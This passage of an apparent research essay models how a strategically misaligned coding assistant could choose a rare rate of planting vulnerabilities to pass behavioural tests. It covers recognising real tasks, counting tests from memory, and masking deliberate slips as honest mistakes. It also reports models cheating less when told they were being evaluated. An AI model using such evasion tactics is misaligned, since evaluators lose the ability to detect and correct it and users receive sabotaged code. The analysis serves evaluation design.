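The pass probability depends almost entirely on the ratio of M to N. The company must run as many tests as there will be tasks after release to bring it down to 50%, and no amount of testing takes it below about 37%. More testing still lowers the model's chance of success. With 10,000 tasks after release, 10,000 tests would reduce that chance from 72% to 25%, and 100,000 tests to 3.5%. A smaller release has a similar effect, because a model with fewer opportunities must take more risk on each task, including the tests.

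These results change only moderately if release has some value of its own. If being released is worth as much to the assistant as planting the backdoor, its best slip rate falls to 0.017% and its pass probability rises to 84%. If release instead has a negative value half the size of the backdoor's positive value, the rate rises to 0.031% and the pass probability falls to 73%.

The same formula applies to a model that would gain from slipping many times but expects the company to withdraw it after the first slip. Such a model can slip at most once, so if it gains nothing from honest work, it should choose the same rate as a model that would gain from only one slip. Monitoring after release can therefore make a strategic model harder to catch in testing, even though it limits the damage to a single slip.

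The best rate depends on the model's goal. If later slips are worth something, but less than the first, the best rate lies between the one-act rate and 1/(N + 1). A model that needs many successes has to take greater risks. If the assistant had to plant at least 20 vulnerabilities in its 10,000 tasks to achieve anything, its best rate would be about 0.22%, and its chance of passing would be 11%.

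### Would the model stay just below the detection limit?

Informal accounts often describe a deceptive model that misbehaves just rarely enough to escape notice. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) describes the danger as harmful actions too rare for testing to observe but frequent enough to cause damage at scale. This might suggest that the model would set its slip rate just below the detection limit, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tests and a 95% chance of detection.

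That would be a poor choice for most of the models considered here. Even at 0.25%, a little below the limit, a model would fail 92% of the time. The model that values every slip equally (u = 0) would get only 40% of its best possible payoff at the limit. The model that needs a single success would do far worse, with its chance of success falling from 72% to 5%.

The first of these models does best with a slip rate of about 1/N, a third of the detection limit of 3/N, and the tests catch it 63% of the time. The one-act model does best at about a twelfth of the limit, where the tests catch it 21% of the time. If it had a million tasks after release, its best rate would be less than 1/400 of the limit.

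A strategic model would choose a slip rate close to the limit only if it had particular goals. With u = −0.002, it would choose almost exactly 0.3%, and the assistant that needs 20 vulnerabilities comes fairly close at 0.22%. Both usually fail, and neither has found a way to avoid detection, but they accept the risk because a lower rate would serve their goals even worse.

The 95% in the detection limit is the testers' convention and does not affect the slip rate the model chooses. If the testers defined the limit at 50% probability instead, the limit would fall to 0.07%, below the best rate for the model with u = 0. To predict the slip rate, an evaluator needs to know what the model is trying to achieve as well as how many tests there are.

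The table gives the best rate for each goal with 1,000 tests and 10,000 tasks after release.

| The model's goal | Best slip rate | Pass probability | Slips expected if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many slips, and it dislikes honest work (u = −0.1) | 9.2% | Practically zero | 918 |
| Many slips, and it slightly dislikes honest work (u = −0.002) | 0.3% | 5% | 30 |
| At least 20 slips | 0.22% | 11% | 22 |
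| Many slips, and honest work is worth nothing to it (u = 0) | 0.1% | 37% | 10 |
| One slip | 0.024% | 79% | 2.4 |
| Many slips, but it gains a little from honest work (u = 0.001) | 0 | 100% | 0 |

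## What does a clean record prove if the rate was chosen to pass?

A strategic model that gains nothing from honest work (u = 0) passes N tests with probability

(N/(N + 1))^N

This never falls below 1/e, or about 37%, for any N. If an aligned model never slips, a clean record divides the odds of misalignment by at most e, or about 2.7. A company that starts by putting the chance of misalignment at 50% can lower that estimate to about 27%, but no further, however many tests it runs.

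If the slip rate were fixed, a longer clean record would be stronger evidence, because the company should expect more slips in more tests. A strategic model lowers its rate as the number of tests grows, which keeps the expected number of slips close to one. If the company doubles the number of tests, each clean result therefore counts for about half as much. A clean result on a single test halves the odds that the model is strategic, and a clean record over a million tests divides them by only about 2.7.

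The limit of 2.7 applies to a model with u = 0. A clean record is stronger evidence against a model for which honest work has negative value, and weaker evidence against one that needs to slip only once. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 tasks after release, a clean record lowers the chance that the assistant is a one-slip model from 50% to only 44%.

This limit applies even when the model can't recognise tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) attributes the weakness of behavioural testing mainly to clues that let a model tell evaluation from real use, rather than to too few tests. The coding assistant has no such clues, but it knows how many tests there are and behaves well often enough to have a reasonable chance of passing them.

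*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) describes a related limit in a model where an employer keeps a worker on probation and chooses how intensively to test him. A bad worker can imitate a good one but, other things being equal, would rather not. The employer learns something only while the bad worker acts differently from a good one, but a more informative test gives him more reason to imitate. The employer therefore has a limited "information budget", and if she exceeds it, both kinds of worker behave alike.

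However, her limit is on how fast she learns, not how much. If the loss from imitation is large enough or the loss from probation small enough, she can keep testing gently until she hires only good workers and fires only bad ones. This works because the bad worker loses something at every moment of imitation. The coding assistant loses nothing by behaving well in the test itself, and good behaviour has a downside for it only because it has to use the same slip rate after release.

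### What more testing still buys

More testing still reduces the damage a strategic model would do. The table assumes u = 0, a 50% prior and 10,000 tasks after release. The last column allows for the chance that the assistant is aligned.

| Tests | Chosen slip rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Vulnerabilities if misaligned | Vulnerabilities expected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
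| 1 | 50% | 33% | 5,000 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 28% | 909 | 253 |
| 100 | 1% | 27% | 99 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 27% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 27% | 1 | 0.27 |

If the company runs ten times as many tests, a misaligned assistant does a tenth as much damage. To limit the assistant to about one vulnerability, the company must run as many tests as there will be tasks after release.

*Friend or Foe* (2025) summarises the work of Chen and colleagues as showing that enough tests give a developer the best possible outcome, because misaligned models either eventually slip and fail or behave well to avoid detection. At u = 0, detection stops improving almost at once, so nearly all the benefit of further testing comes from better behaviour by the models that pass.

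### Whether it is misaligned and how often it would slip

A company can ask whether an assistant with a clean record is misaligned, and how often it would slip if it were. The uniform prior and the derived prior, which puts all its weight on the rate a strategic model would choose, lead to almost the same estimate of the slip rate but very different probabilities of misalignment. The table shows both estimates after 1,000 clean tests, again starting from a 50% probability of misalignment.

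| | Uniform prior | Derived prior (u = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass probability | 0.1% | 37% |
| Average slip rate of a misaligned assistant that passed | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the assistant is misaligned | 0.1% | 27% |
| Vulnerabilities expected in 10,000 tasks | 0.01 | 2.7 |

Both slip rates are about 1/N. Under the uniform prior, 1/N is the average rate among the few misaligned assistants that pass the tests, whereas a strategic model chooses that rate. If a thousand misaligned assistants took the tests, about one would pass under the uniform prior and about 368 under the derived prior.

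The two priors therefore give estimates of expected damage that differ by a factor of about 270, and more testing widens the gap. Under the uniform prior, a tenfold increase in testing cuts both the chance of misalignment and the slip rate by a factor of ten, so the expected damage falls a hundredfold, compared with only tenfold under the derived prior. After 10,000 clean tests, the factor is about 2,700.

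*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural tests can measure how far a model complies under stated conditions but cannot verify that it is aligned in general. Its argument concerns models that behave differently when they are being evaluated, which the coding assistant does not do. Even so, the company learns much more from a thousand clean tests about how often the assistant slips than about its goals.

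For some decisions, the slip rate is what matters. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that someone deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should ask when imperfect alignment is good enough. In Chen and colleagues' model, a developer faces a simple version of this choice and compares the benefit of a task done properly with the harm of one done badly.

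Suppose one vulnerability does as much harm as 5,000 properly done tasks do good. The company then gains from releasing the assistant if it expects fewer than one slip in 5,001 tasks. Under the uniform prior, 69 clean tests are enough. Under the derived prior, the company needs about 1,350, and would still think there is a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned. With more than 5,000 tests, it would gain from releasing the assistant even if it knew that the assistant was misaligned, because a strategic model facing that many tests would slip too rarely for the harm to outweigh the good.

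In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a company that would gain from releasing an assistant it knew to be misaligned has no reason to reject one that slips during testing. An assistant that foresaw this would slip more often, and releasing it would no longer be worthwhile. The company therefore has to commit to rejecting any assistant that slips, even when it would rather make an exception. Without that commitment, they find, the company can do no better on average than if it identified every misaligned assistant and released only the aligned ones.

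Whether the assistant is misaligned still matters when one slip would be a disaster. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one vulnerability in 10,000 tasks is 0.09% under the uniform prior and 27% under the derived prior. Misalignment also matters if the company later changes how it uses the assistant. A model that slips by accident has no particular reason to slip more often when the tests end. A strategic model slips on only 0.1% of tasks because it cannot tell whether it is still being tested, so it might slip far more often if it learned that the tests had ended.

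### Testing removes the careless first

A company need not choose between these priors, because a misaligned assistant could be either an accidental slipper or a strategic model. Suppose that before testing the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant is aligned, a 9% chance that it is an accidental slipper with a uniform prior over its slip rate, and a 1% chance that it is strategic with u = 0. After N clean tests, the relative weights are

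- aligned: 0.9
- accidental: 0.09 × 1/(N + 1)
- strategic: 0.01 × (N/(N + 1))^N

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities in the table. Each row assumes that the total number of tests was available to a strategic model from the start.

| Clean tests | Accidental slipper | Strategic model | Strategic share of the remaining doubt | Vulnerabilities expected in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
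| 0 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 550 |
| 10 | 0.90% | 0.42% | 32% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.099% | 0.41% | 81% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099% | 0.41% | 98% | 0.04 |

The company's estimate of the chance of misalignment falls from 10% to about 0.4%, so the tests have been very useful. But they have ruled out almost all the models that slip by accident and only a little more than half of the strategic ones. After 23 clean tests, strategic models already account for half of the remaining chance of misalignment. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tests of the same kind lowers that chance only from 0.417% to 0.408%, though it also cuts the expected damage tenfold.

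The shift happens even sooner within one long series. If the model knows it faces 1,000 tests, it slips on only 0.1% of tasks from the start. It accounts for 55% of the remaining doubt after the first ten clean results and 91% after the first hundred.

This is a selection effect. Testing is more likely to remove models that slip more often, so the misaligned models that pass are not a representative sample of those tested. The misbehaviour that developers find may be equally unrepresentative. In a review of incidents during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic reported that its Claude models took misaligned actions but never tried to conceal the evidence. Such open misbehaviour is the easiest kind to catch, and a developer would expect to find it whether or not some other model was hiding its slips. These incidents are therefore only weak evidence about whether such hidden slips exist.

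The size of the effect depends on how careless the accidental slippers are. Under the uniform prior, they are very careless, with an average slip rate of 50%. Under the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on low rates, the strategic share after 1,000 clean tests is 70%, compared with 98% under the uniform prior. With a log-uniform prior that goes down to one in a million, the share falls from 10% to about 8%, because many accidental slippers have rates far below any a strategic model would choose and so pass more easily. The strategic model would still account for over a third of the expected vulnerabilities, because it slips more often than most accidental slippers that pass.

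The company therefore cannot conclude from a clean record alone that any remaining danger is probably strategic. It also needs a reason to think that ordinary faults usually occur at rates the tests can detect.

### How far a low prior helps

One could reply that strategic models may be too improbable for this to matter much. In the mixed example, the chance of misalignment after 1,000 clean tests is only 0.4%, even though nearly all of it comes from the strategic model. If the company had given strategic models a prior probability of 0.01% instead of 1%, and added the difference to the prior for alignment, the chance of misalignment after the tests would be about 0.014%, and most of that would come from models that slip by accident.

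The reply's arithmetic is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the low prior. A thousand clean tests can lower the probability that a model slips accidentally from 9% to about 1 in 10,000. To reach the same figure for a strategic model, the company must start from a probability of about 1 in 3,700, and it needs grounds for that prior other than the clean record.

Developers do offer such grounds. The section on prior expectations in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers experience with earlier models, the incentives created by training, and the difficulty of producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. The last two concern how a model gets its goals, so the limit of 2.7 doesn't apply to them.

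Experience with earlier models is harder to assess, because some of it is itself clean records. Suppose a developer's training method either always produces strategic models or never does. Each model that passes its tests then divides the odds of the first possibility by about 2.7, and five such models divide them by about 150. This calculation assumes that the earlier models were as capable of strategy as the new one, and that each cared only about its own gains after release. A model that also cared about the release of its successors would have had a reason to slip less often.

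A clean record in real use can be much stronger evidence. A model that chose a slip rate of 0.1% to pass 1,000 tests has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a slip. If it expected the company to withdraw it after one slip, it would have chosen a lower rate, and its chance of completing those tasks without a slip would be 1 in 11. In both cases, the record is evidence only if someone checks the work and notices slips, and ordinary work has no planted problems with known answers to check against.

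A developer can also argue that its models are not yet capable of this kind of deception. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview did not have dangerous coherent goals and could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. An argument from inability could justify a very low prior, but the developer has to make it again for each stronger model. In August 2026, Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, quoted an Anthropic report in which the company said it was less confident in an assessment of an unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured gains in capability.

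Testing will not settle a disagreement about this prior. If one evaluator initially puts the chance that the assistant is strategic at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%, a thousand clean tests lower their estimates to about 0.4% and 0.004%. The estimates would still differ by a factor of about 100 after a million clean tests.

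## What if the model misjudges the tests, or can sometimes recognise them?

A model chooses its slip rate based on the number of tests it expects, but its chance of passing depends on the number the company runs. Suppose the coding assistant gains nothing from honest work (u = 0) and expects 1,000 tests, but the company runs 5,000. It slips on about 0.1% of tasks, so its chance of passing is (1,000/1,001)^5,000, or about 0.7%. If it had expected all 5,000, it would have slipped on 0.02% of tasks and had a 37% chance of passing.

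If a model expects n tests but faces N, it passes them all with a probability of about e^(−N/n). A clean record can therefore cut the odds of misalignment by far more than a factor of 2.7 if the model underestimated the number of tests. The evidence grows exponentially with N, as it does for any fixed slip rate. The table assumes a 50% prior and an assistant that expects 1,000 tests.

| Tests the company runs | Pass probability | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
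|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

A model that overestimates the number of tests is harder to catch but does less harm. If the assistant expects 10,000 tests and faces 1,000, it passes 90% of the time and then plants about one vulnerability in 10,000 tasks.

The company could try to exploit this by announcing 1,000 tests and running 5,000. A model that merely suspects the trick gains little protection. If it thinks 1,000 and 5,000 tests are equally likely, it does better by aiming to pass the shorter series, so its best slip rate is still about 0.09%, which gives it only a 1.1% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. If it is 90% sure of the longer series, its best rate drops to 0.024%, and it passes 5,000 tests 29% of the time. The trick works until models expect it, which they might if their training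 data include reports of earlier evaluations.

### Adding tests after a clean record

Now suppose the company planned 1,000 tests, saw no slips and decided to run 4,000 more. If it mistakenly derived its prior again, this time for 5,000 tests, it would get a slip rate of 0.02%, a pass probability of 37% and a 27% chance of misalignment, the same chance as before the extra tests.

Deriving the prior again would be a mistake, because the model set its slip rate before the company changed its plan. A model that expected 1,000 tests slips on 0.1% of the extra tasks too, so each extra clean result multiplies the odds of misalignment by about 0.999. After 4,000 extra clean results, the chance of misalignment is 0.7%. The new prior would make the company overstate that chance about fortyfold.

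The answer changes if the model foresaw the extra tests. If it knows that the company always extends a clean series to 5,000, it will set its rate for 5,000 from the start. In an intermediate case, the model learns of the extension after the first 1,000 tests, perhaps through further training, and could then choose a new rate for the remaining 4,000. It would have a 37% chance of passing each part and a 13.5% chance of passing both, so a clean record would leave a 12% chance of misalignment.

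Statisticians have a related debate about optional stopping, or using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) argues that this causes trouble for priors chosen by convention, especially those that depend on the sample size or the stopping rule. The Jeffreys prior for a rate, for example, changes with the stopping rule.

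A derived prior is not one of these, though it may look like one because its formula contains the number of tests. That number is how many tests the model expected, which does not change when the company runs more. De Heide and Grünwald accept that optional stopping is harmless for someone whose prior adequately represents their beliefs. The company meets that condition only if it really believes the model expected 1,000 tests.

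### Drawing the number of tests at random

The company could instead choose the number of tests at random and tell the model how it does so. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose between 1,000 and 5,000 tests. The model's best rate is again 0.09%, and its chance of passing is 21%. With a fixed series of 3,000 tests, the same number on average, the model would pass 37% of the time.

However, before testing, the company should expect more vulnerabilities from a misaligned assistant under the coin toss (1.9) than under the fixed series (1.2). The assistant slips more often, so it is caught more often but does more damage when it passes. With u = 0, randomising can never reduce the expected damage for a given average number of tests. This is because, at any slip rate, the model's chance of passing, averaged over long and short series, is at least as high as its chance of passing a series of average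 length.

The effect is most extreme when the number of tests follows a geometric distribution, meaning that before every task the company stops testing with the same fixed probability. If the average number of tests is m, a model with slip rate p passes with probability 1/(1 + mp). Its expected payoff with u = 0 is

M × p / (1 + mp)

This rises up to p = 1, so the model does best by slipping on every task. It then gets through only if there are no tests, which happens with probability 1/(m + 1). With an average of 1,000 tests, that is about 0.1%, compared with 37% for a model using the best slip rate against a fixed 1,000. A single clean test would rule out a model that always slips.

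The drawback is that the company must actually release about one model in 1,000 untested. If that model is misaligned, it plants a vulnerability in each of its 10,000 tasks. The expected damage before testing is about 10 vulnerabilities, compared with 3.7 for a fixed 1,000 tests.

The company might prefer to guarantee at least one test. But if the model knows about the guarantee, slipping every time is no longer its best strategy. With one certain test and an average of 1,000 tests in total, the model's best slip rate is about 3.1%. Its chance of passing also rises to about 3.1%, thirty times what it was without the guarantee.

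A small compliance payoff changes the model's behaviour completely. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues show that under a geometric distribution a model either always slips or never does. On the scale used here, it never slips if u is above 1/(m + 1) and always slips if u is below it. The threshold is the same for a fixed series of m tests, but the slip rate then rises gradually as u falls below it.

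Random testing also raises the agent's best slip rate in the testing game of Tewolde and colleagues, where u = 0.1. In their simplest example, the tester runs each further test with probability 4/5, up to a maximum of two. That rate is then about 45%, compared with 26% if both tests were certain.

### Models that remember

The analysis so far assumes that the model cannot remember earlier tasks. A model that remembers them can count them, so if it knows there will be exactly 1,000 tests, it behaves well 1,000 times and then slips freely. Chen and colleagues compare models with and without memory, and developers who can and cannot commit to a testing plan.

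Their model has one task after release. A misaligned AI loses 1 by behaving well on that task and gains R by misbehaving. The table applies their results to a 50% prior and R = 10. It shows the highest average gain the developer can approach by running many tests, measured in units of the value of one properly done task.

| Memory and commitment | A slip costs as much as 1 good task gains | A slip costs as much as 100 good tasks gain |
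|---|---|---|
| AI forgets, developer commits | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| AI forgets, developer cannot commit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI remembers, developer commits to a random number of tests | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| AI remembers, developer cannot commit | 0 | 0 |

The developer would gain 0.5 by identifying every misaligned AI and releasing only the aligned ones, and this is the most it can gain when slips are very harmful. With a forgetful AI, many tests bring the gain close to 0.5, and the developer does not need to commit to rejecting an AI that slips, because it would not want to release one anyway.

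When slips do less harm, the developer can gain more by tolerating some of them. With R = 10, a misaligned AI finds release worthwhile as long as it has to behave well no more than 10/11 of the time. The developer can therefore set a threshold slightly below 10/11 and accept any AI that behaves well in at least that share of a long series of tests. A misaligned AI will aim to score just above the threshold, and the developer still profits from releasing it. This works only if the developer commits to the rule, because an AI that expects to be released anyway has no reason to behave well.

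If the AI remembers earlier tasks, the developer has to stop it from predicting when the tests will end. When slips are very harmful, the developer can choose any number of tests from 0 to 1,000 with equal probability. The AI then does best to slip on the first task. The first real task is equally likely to be at any position in the series, so waiting does not improve the AI's odds, and it risks having to behave well after release. A slip on the first task avoids the tests only if the developer draws zero, a chance of 1 in 1,001.

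When slips do less harm, the developer can make release more likely at each successive stage. The AI then behaves well until the last possible task, which it has only about a 1 in 11 chance of reaching.

These random plans fail if the developer cannot commit to them. Suppose a slip does as much harm as 100 good tasks do good, and the plan draws zero tests. The developer is then supposed to release the AI untested, knowing that a misaligned AI would slip at once. With a 50% prior on misalignment, the developer would rather run a test. A misaligned AI that foresees this knows that the first task is a test, so it behaves well. The same reasoning applies to the second task and every later one. The AI therefore never slips in testing, and a clean record does not change the developer's prior.

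Chen and colleagues consider commitment a much stronger assumption for an AI that remembers, because the developer must sometimes release such an AI blindly. With a forgetful AI, the developer only has to turn down some AIs that would have been worth releasing. The difficulty disappears if the misaligned AI would rather behave well than not be released, because the developer can then induce good behaviour whether or not the AI remembers and whether or not the developer can commit.

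The random plan also depends on there being only one real task, but the coding assistant will have 10,000. If it could remember and knew that there would be at most 1,000 tests, it could behave well for 1,000 tasks and still have at least 9,000 real ones left. For a long release, randomising the number of tests is therefore a poor substitute for making the model forget.

### When some real tasks are unmistakable

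A single slip rate also no longer describes the model if some tasks look different from others. Kovařík and colleagues consider a forgetful AI that sometimes finds a "smoking gun", something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. On most tasks it finds nothing informative. It always behaves well when it is sure it is being tested and always slips when it is sure it is in real use. The open question is what it does when it can't be sure.

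Suppose tests never contain a smoking gun, but a share q of real tasks do. Chen and colleagues derive the best strategy in an appendix. With u = 0, the AI behaves well on an uninformative task with probability

N / ((N + 1)(1 − q))

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. It reaches certainty when q is at least 1/(N + 1). With 1,000 tests, the coding assistant therefore needs to recognise only about one real task in 1,000. It can then behave perfectly throughout testing and wait for an opportunity that carries no risk.

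The table gives the results for 1,000 and 10,000 tests, with 10,000 tasks after release.

| Share of real tasks it recognises | Pass probability, 1,000 tests | Vulnerabilities if released | Pass probability, 10,000 tests | Vulnerabilities if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 41% | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.05% | 61% | 10 | 100% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |

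Once the pass probability reaches 100%, a clean record provides no evidence, and further tests affect neither the chance of catching the model nor the damage it does. More testing can also make detection less likely. If the model recognises 0.05% of real tasks, 1,000 tests catch it 39% of the time and 10,000 tests never catch it, although the longer series halves the damage.

An assistant that dislikes honest work has less reason to wait. With u = −0.1, waiting is worthwhile only if it recognises at least one in 11 real tasks. Below that share, enough tests would almost certainly catch it.

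Recognising tests has a different effect from recognising real use. Suppose the assistant can identify 90% of the tests with certainty but can never be sure that a task is real. It behaves well on the tests it recognises and chooses its slip rate as if the other 100 were the whole series. With u = 0, it slips on about 1% of uninformative tasks and still passes 37% of the time. The company has wasted 900 tests, and the damage after release is ten times as great, but the other 100 tests still limit how often the assistant slips.

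### Signs that also appear in tests

Chen and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for the case where the AI receives imperfect signals about where it is. If every signal has at least some minimum probability of appearing in each test, a large enough number of tests will catch a misaligned AI almost surely. This holds for any finite set of signals, however accurate, even if the signals are correlated from one test to the next.

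The proof relies on the AI's dislike of good behaviour. With R = 10, the AI gains from release only if it slips at least 1/11 of the time after at least one signal. That signal also appears in tests, so the AI will eventually slip in one. If every signal appears in at least 1% of tests, the AI's chance of passing is at most about 40% with 1,000 tests and about 1% with 5,000. This condition fails if a signal appears only in real use.

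The result doesn't carry over to u = 0, where the AI can slip as rarely as it likes. Under the same paper's formula for noisy signals, such an AI slips only when a task looks real, at a rate that lets it pass testing about 37% of the time. This multiplies the damage after release by how often real tasks look real, divided by how often tests look real.

That ratio can be large. When Williams and colleagues had a language model classify transcripts, it labelled real use as real about 86 times as often as it labelled traditional evaluations as real. If the coding assistant could tell real use from tests equally well, 1,000 tests would still catch it 63% of the time, but after passing it would plant about 860 vulnerabilities instead of 10.

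A sign can also satisfy the condition and still appear too rarely in testing for the company to be likely to catch the assistant. Suppose a sign appears in 1% of real tasks and in one test in 100,000. An assistant that slipped every time it saw this sign would pass 1,000 tests 99% of the time and then plant about 100 vulnerabilities. The company would need around 100,000 tests for the sign to appear once on average.

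This helps to reconcile the result with *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, which argues that a model may be able to switch its behaviour reliably by combining many weak cues. If ten independent cues are each twice as common in real use as in tests, all ten appear together about 1,000 times as often in real use. Tests could still produce that combination, so enough of them would catch a model that disliked good behaviour, but that might take more tests than any company could run.

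Current models can often recognise tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test and real transcripts to tell apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. These average scores do not show whether some real tasks contain a sign that no test does. Such a sign would make further testing useless.

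Models may also recognise a test without acting on it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what a model hiding its slips would do. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did.

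*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a small experiment that added one sentence to an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. When told that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time, down from 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, but for Fable 5.2 in that environment, an evaluator would need at least two slip rates.

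## What changes when honest models also make mistakes?

So far the company has treated one vulnerability as proof of misalignment. But well-meaning programmers write insecure code by accident, and a coding assistant may do the same. Suppose an honest assistant makes this kind of mistake on 1% of tasks. Only about 1 in 23,000 honest assistants would then get through 1,000 tests without one, so the company can no longer require a clean record. It has to check whether an assistant produced more vulnerabilities than honest mistakes would explain.

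An honest assistant makes 10 mistakes on average in 1,000 tests, with a standard deviation of about 3. If a misaligned assistant makes the same mistakes and adds six deliberate vulnerabilities, its total of 16 is still within two standard deviations of the honest average. A deliberate slip rate of 0.6% can therefore look like bad luck. Running 100,000 tests instead lowers the rate that can be hidden only about tenfold, to 0.06%. The honest average is then 1,000 and the standard deviation about 31, so a misaligned assistant can add about 63 deliberate slips and stay within two standard deviations.

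### The square-root rule

If honest models err at a rate ε, N tests produce Nε mistakes on average, with a standard deviation close to √(Nε). An excess of k standard deviations is k√(Nε) slips. Dividing by N gives the deliberate rate that fits within it:

k√(ε/N)

When honest models also make mistakes, the defection rate that can go undetected shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of tests, whereas the rule-of-three bound shrinks as 1/N. To halve the undetected rate, the company needs four times as many tests instead of twice as many.

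Scientists who measure faint radioactivity have the same problem, because their detectors register some counts even when no source is present. NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account by the US standards agency of a 1968 paper by the chemist Lloyd Currie, gives the standard limits. With no background, a source is detectable if it produces 3 counts on average, which is the rule of three again. With a well-known background, it must produce 3.29 standard deviations more than the background, if the risks of a false alarm and of a miss are both 5%. The instrument maker Ludlum Measurements gives a formula that covers both cases. For a background known exactly, it becomes

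detectable slip rate ≈ (2.71 + 3.29√(Nε)) / N

where 2.71 is an approximation to the 3. For 1,000 tests and a 1% error rate, the detection limit is 1.3%, more than four times the 0.3% that applies if honest models never err. For 100,000 tests it is 0.11% instead of 0.003%. The first term is the larger one only while the company expects fewer than about 0.7 honest mistakes in the whole series. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 70 tests.

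The company must also know the honest error rate. If it has to estimate that rate by running a trusted model on the same number of tests, the 3.29 rises to 4.65. More tests do not help if the trusted model's error rate is a poor estimate of an honest new model's. If the company knows only that the honest rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, it could miss a deliberate rate of 0.2% however many tests it runs, because an honest rate of 0.9% plus a deliberate rate of 0.2% gives the same total as an honest rate of 1.1%.

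### What an ordinary record proves

Suppose the company releases any assistant whose total is within two standard deviations of the honest average. A strategic assistant with u = 0 makes honest mistakes like any other, gains nothing from them, and chooses how many deliberate slips to add. The table shows its best choice and, for comparison, the damage under the earlier assumption of no honest mistakes.

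| Tests | Vulnerabilities allowed | Deliberate slip rate | Pass probability | Deliberate slips in 10,000 tasks | If honest models never err |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.59% | 58% | 59 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 119 | 0.17% | 60% | 17 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1,062 | 0.053% | 62% | 5.3 | 0.1 |

When honest models also make mistakes, the derived prior concentrates on a deliberate slip rate proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of tests. Honest mistakes therefore raise the damage about sixfold with 1,000 tests and more than fiftyfold with 100,000. A pass is also slightly weaker evidence of alignment. If the chance of misalignment starts at 50%, a pass lowers it to between 37% and 39%, whereas a clean record lowers it to 27% when honest models never err. If the company instead put a uniform prior on the deliberate slip rate, a pass in 1,000 tests would lower the chance of misalignment to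 0.7%.

The company can learn more from the count than from whether the assistant passes. A count of ten vulnerabilities in 1,000 tests, exactly the average for an honest model, divides the odds of misalignment by about 3.5 and leaves a 22% chance that the assistant is misaligned. A count of 16 still passes, but it multiplies the odds by more than 4 and raises the chance to 82%. Running more tests adds little to the evidence from an average count, which divides the odds by only about 3.9 even in 100,000 tests.

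These figures assume that a misaligned assistant makes as many honest mistakes as an aligned one. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a deceptive AI might favour misbehaviour that evaluators could attribute to an honest mistake. An assistant skilled enough to make no honest mistakes could make deliberate ones up to the limit. With 1,000 tests and a limit of 16, its best slip rate would be about 1.3%, and it would pass 86% of the time. The assistant would look slightly careless to the company, but all of the roughly 130 vulnerabilities it left in 10,000 tasks would be deliberate.

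### Setting a threshold that the model will respond to

The company might respond by lowering the limit from 16 vulnerabilities to 10. A strategic assistant that adjusts to the new limit will lower its deliberate rate, and its chance of passing 1,000 tests will fall from 58% to 26%. If it kept its deliberate rate at 0.59%, its chance would fall to 8%.

| Vulnerabilities allowed | Honest assistants that pass | Deliberate slip rate chosen | Strategic assistants that pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
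|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 0.30% | 26% | 31% |
| 13 | 87% | 0.43% | 44% | 34% |
| 16 | 97% | 0.59% | 58% | 37% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 0.85% | 70% | 41% |

A stricter limit hardly changes how strongly a pass indicates alignment, but it greatly reduces the damage. Before testing, the company should expect a strategic assistant to plant about 34 vulnerabilities with a limit of 16 and about 8 with a limit of 10. However, the limit of 10 would reject 42% of honest assistants, compared with 3% for the limit of 16. The right limit therefore depends on how bad a false alarm is, which a convention such as two standard deviations ignores.

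Nuclear inspectors worked on this problem decades earlier. They compare the material a plant should hold with the amount they measure, and the two never match exactly because of measurement error. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, treat the alarm threshold as a move in a game against an operator who may divert material. An undetected diversion is worth 1 to the operator, a detected one costs b and a false alarm costs h. If α is the probability of a false alarm, the inspector's equilibrium threshold satisfies

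probability of missing a diversion = (b − hα) / (1 + b)

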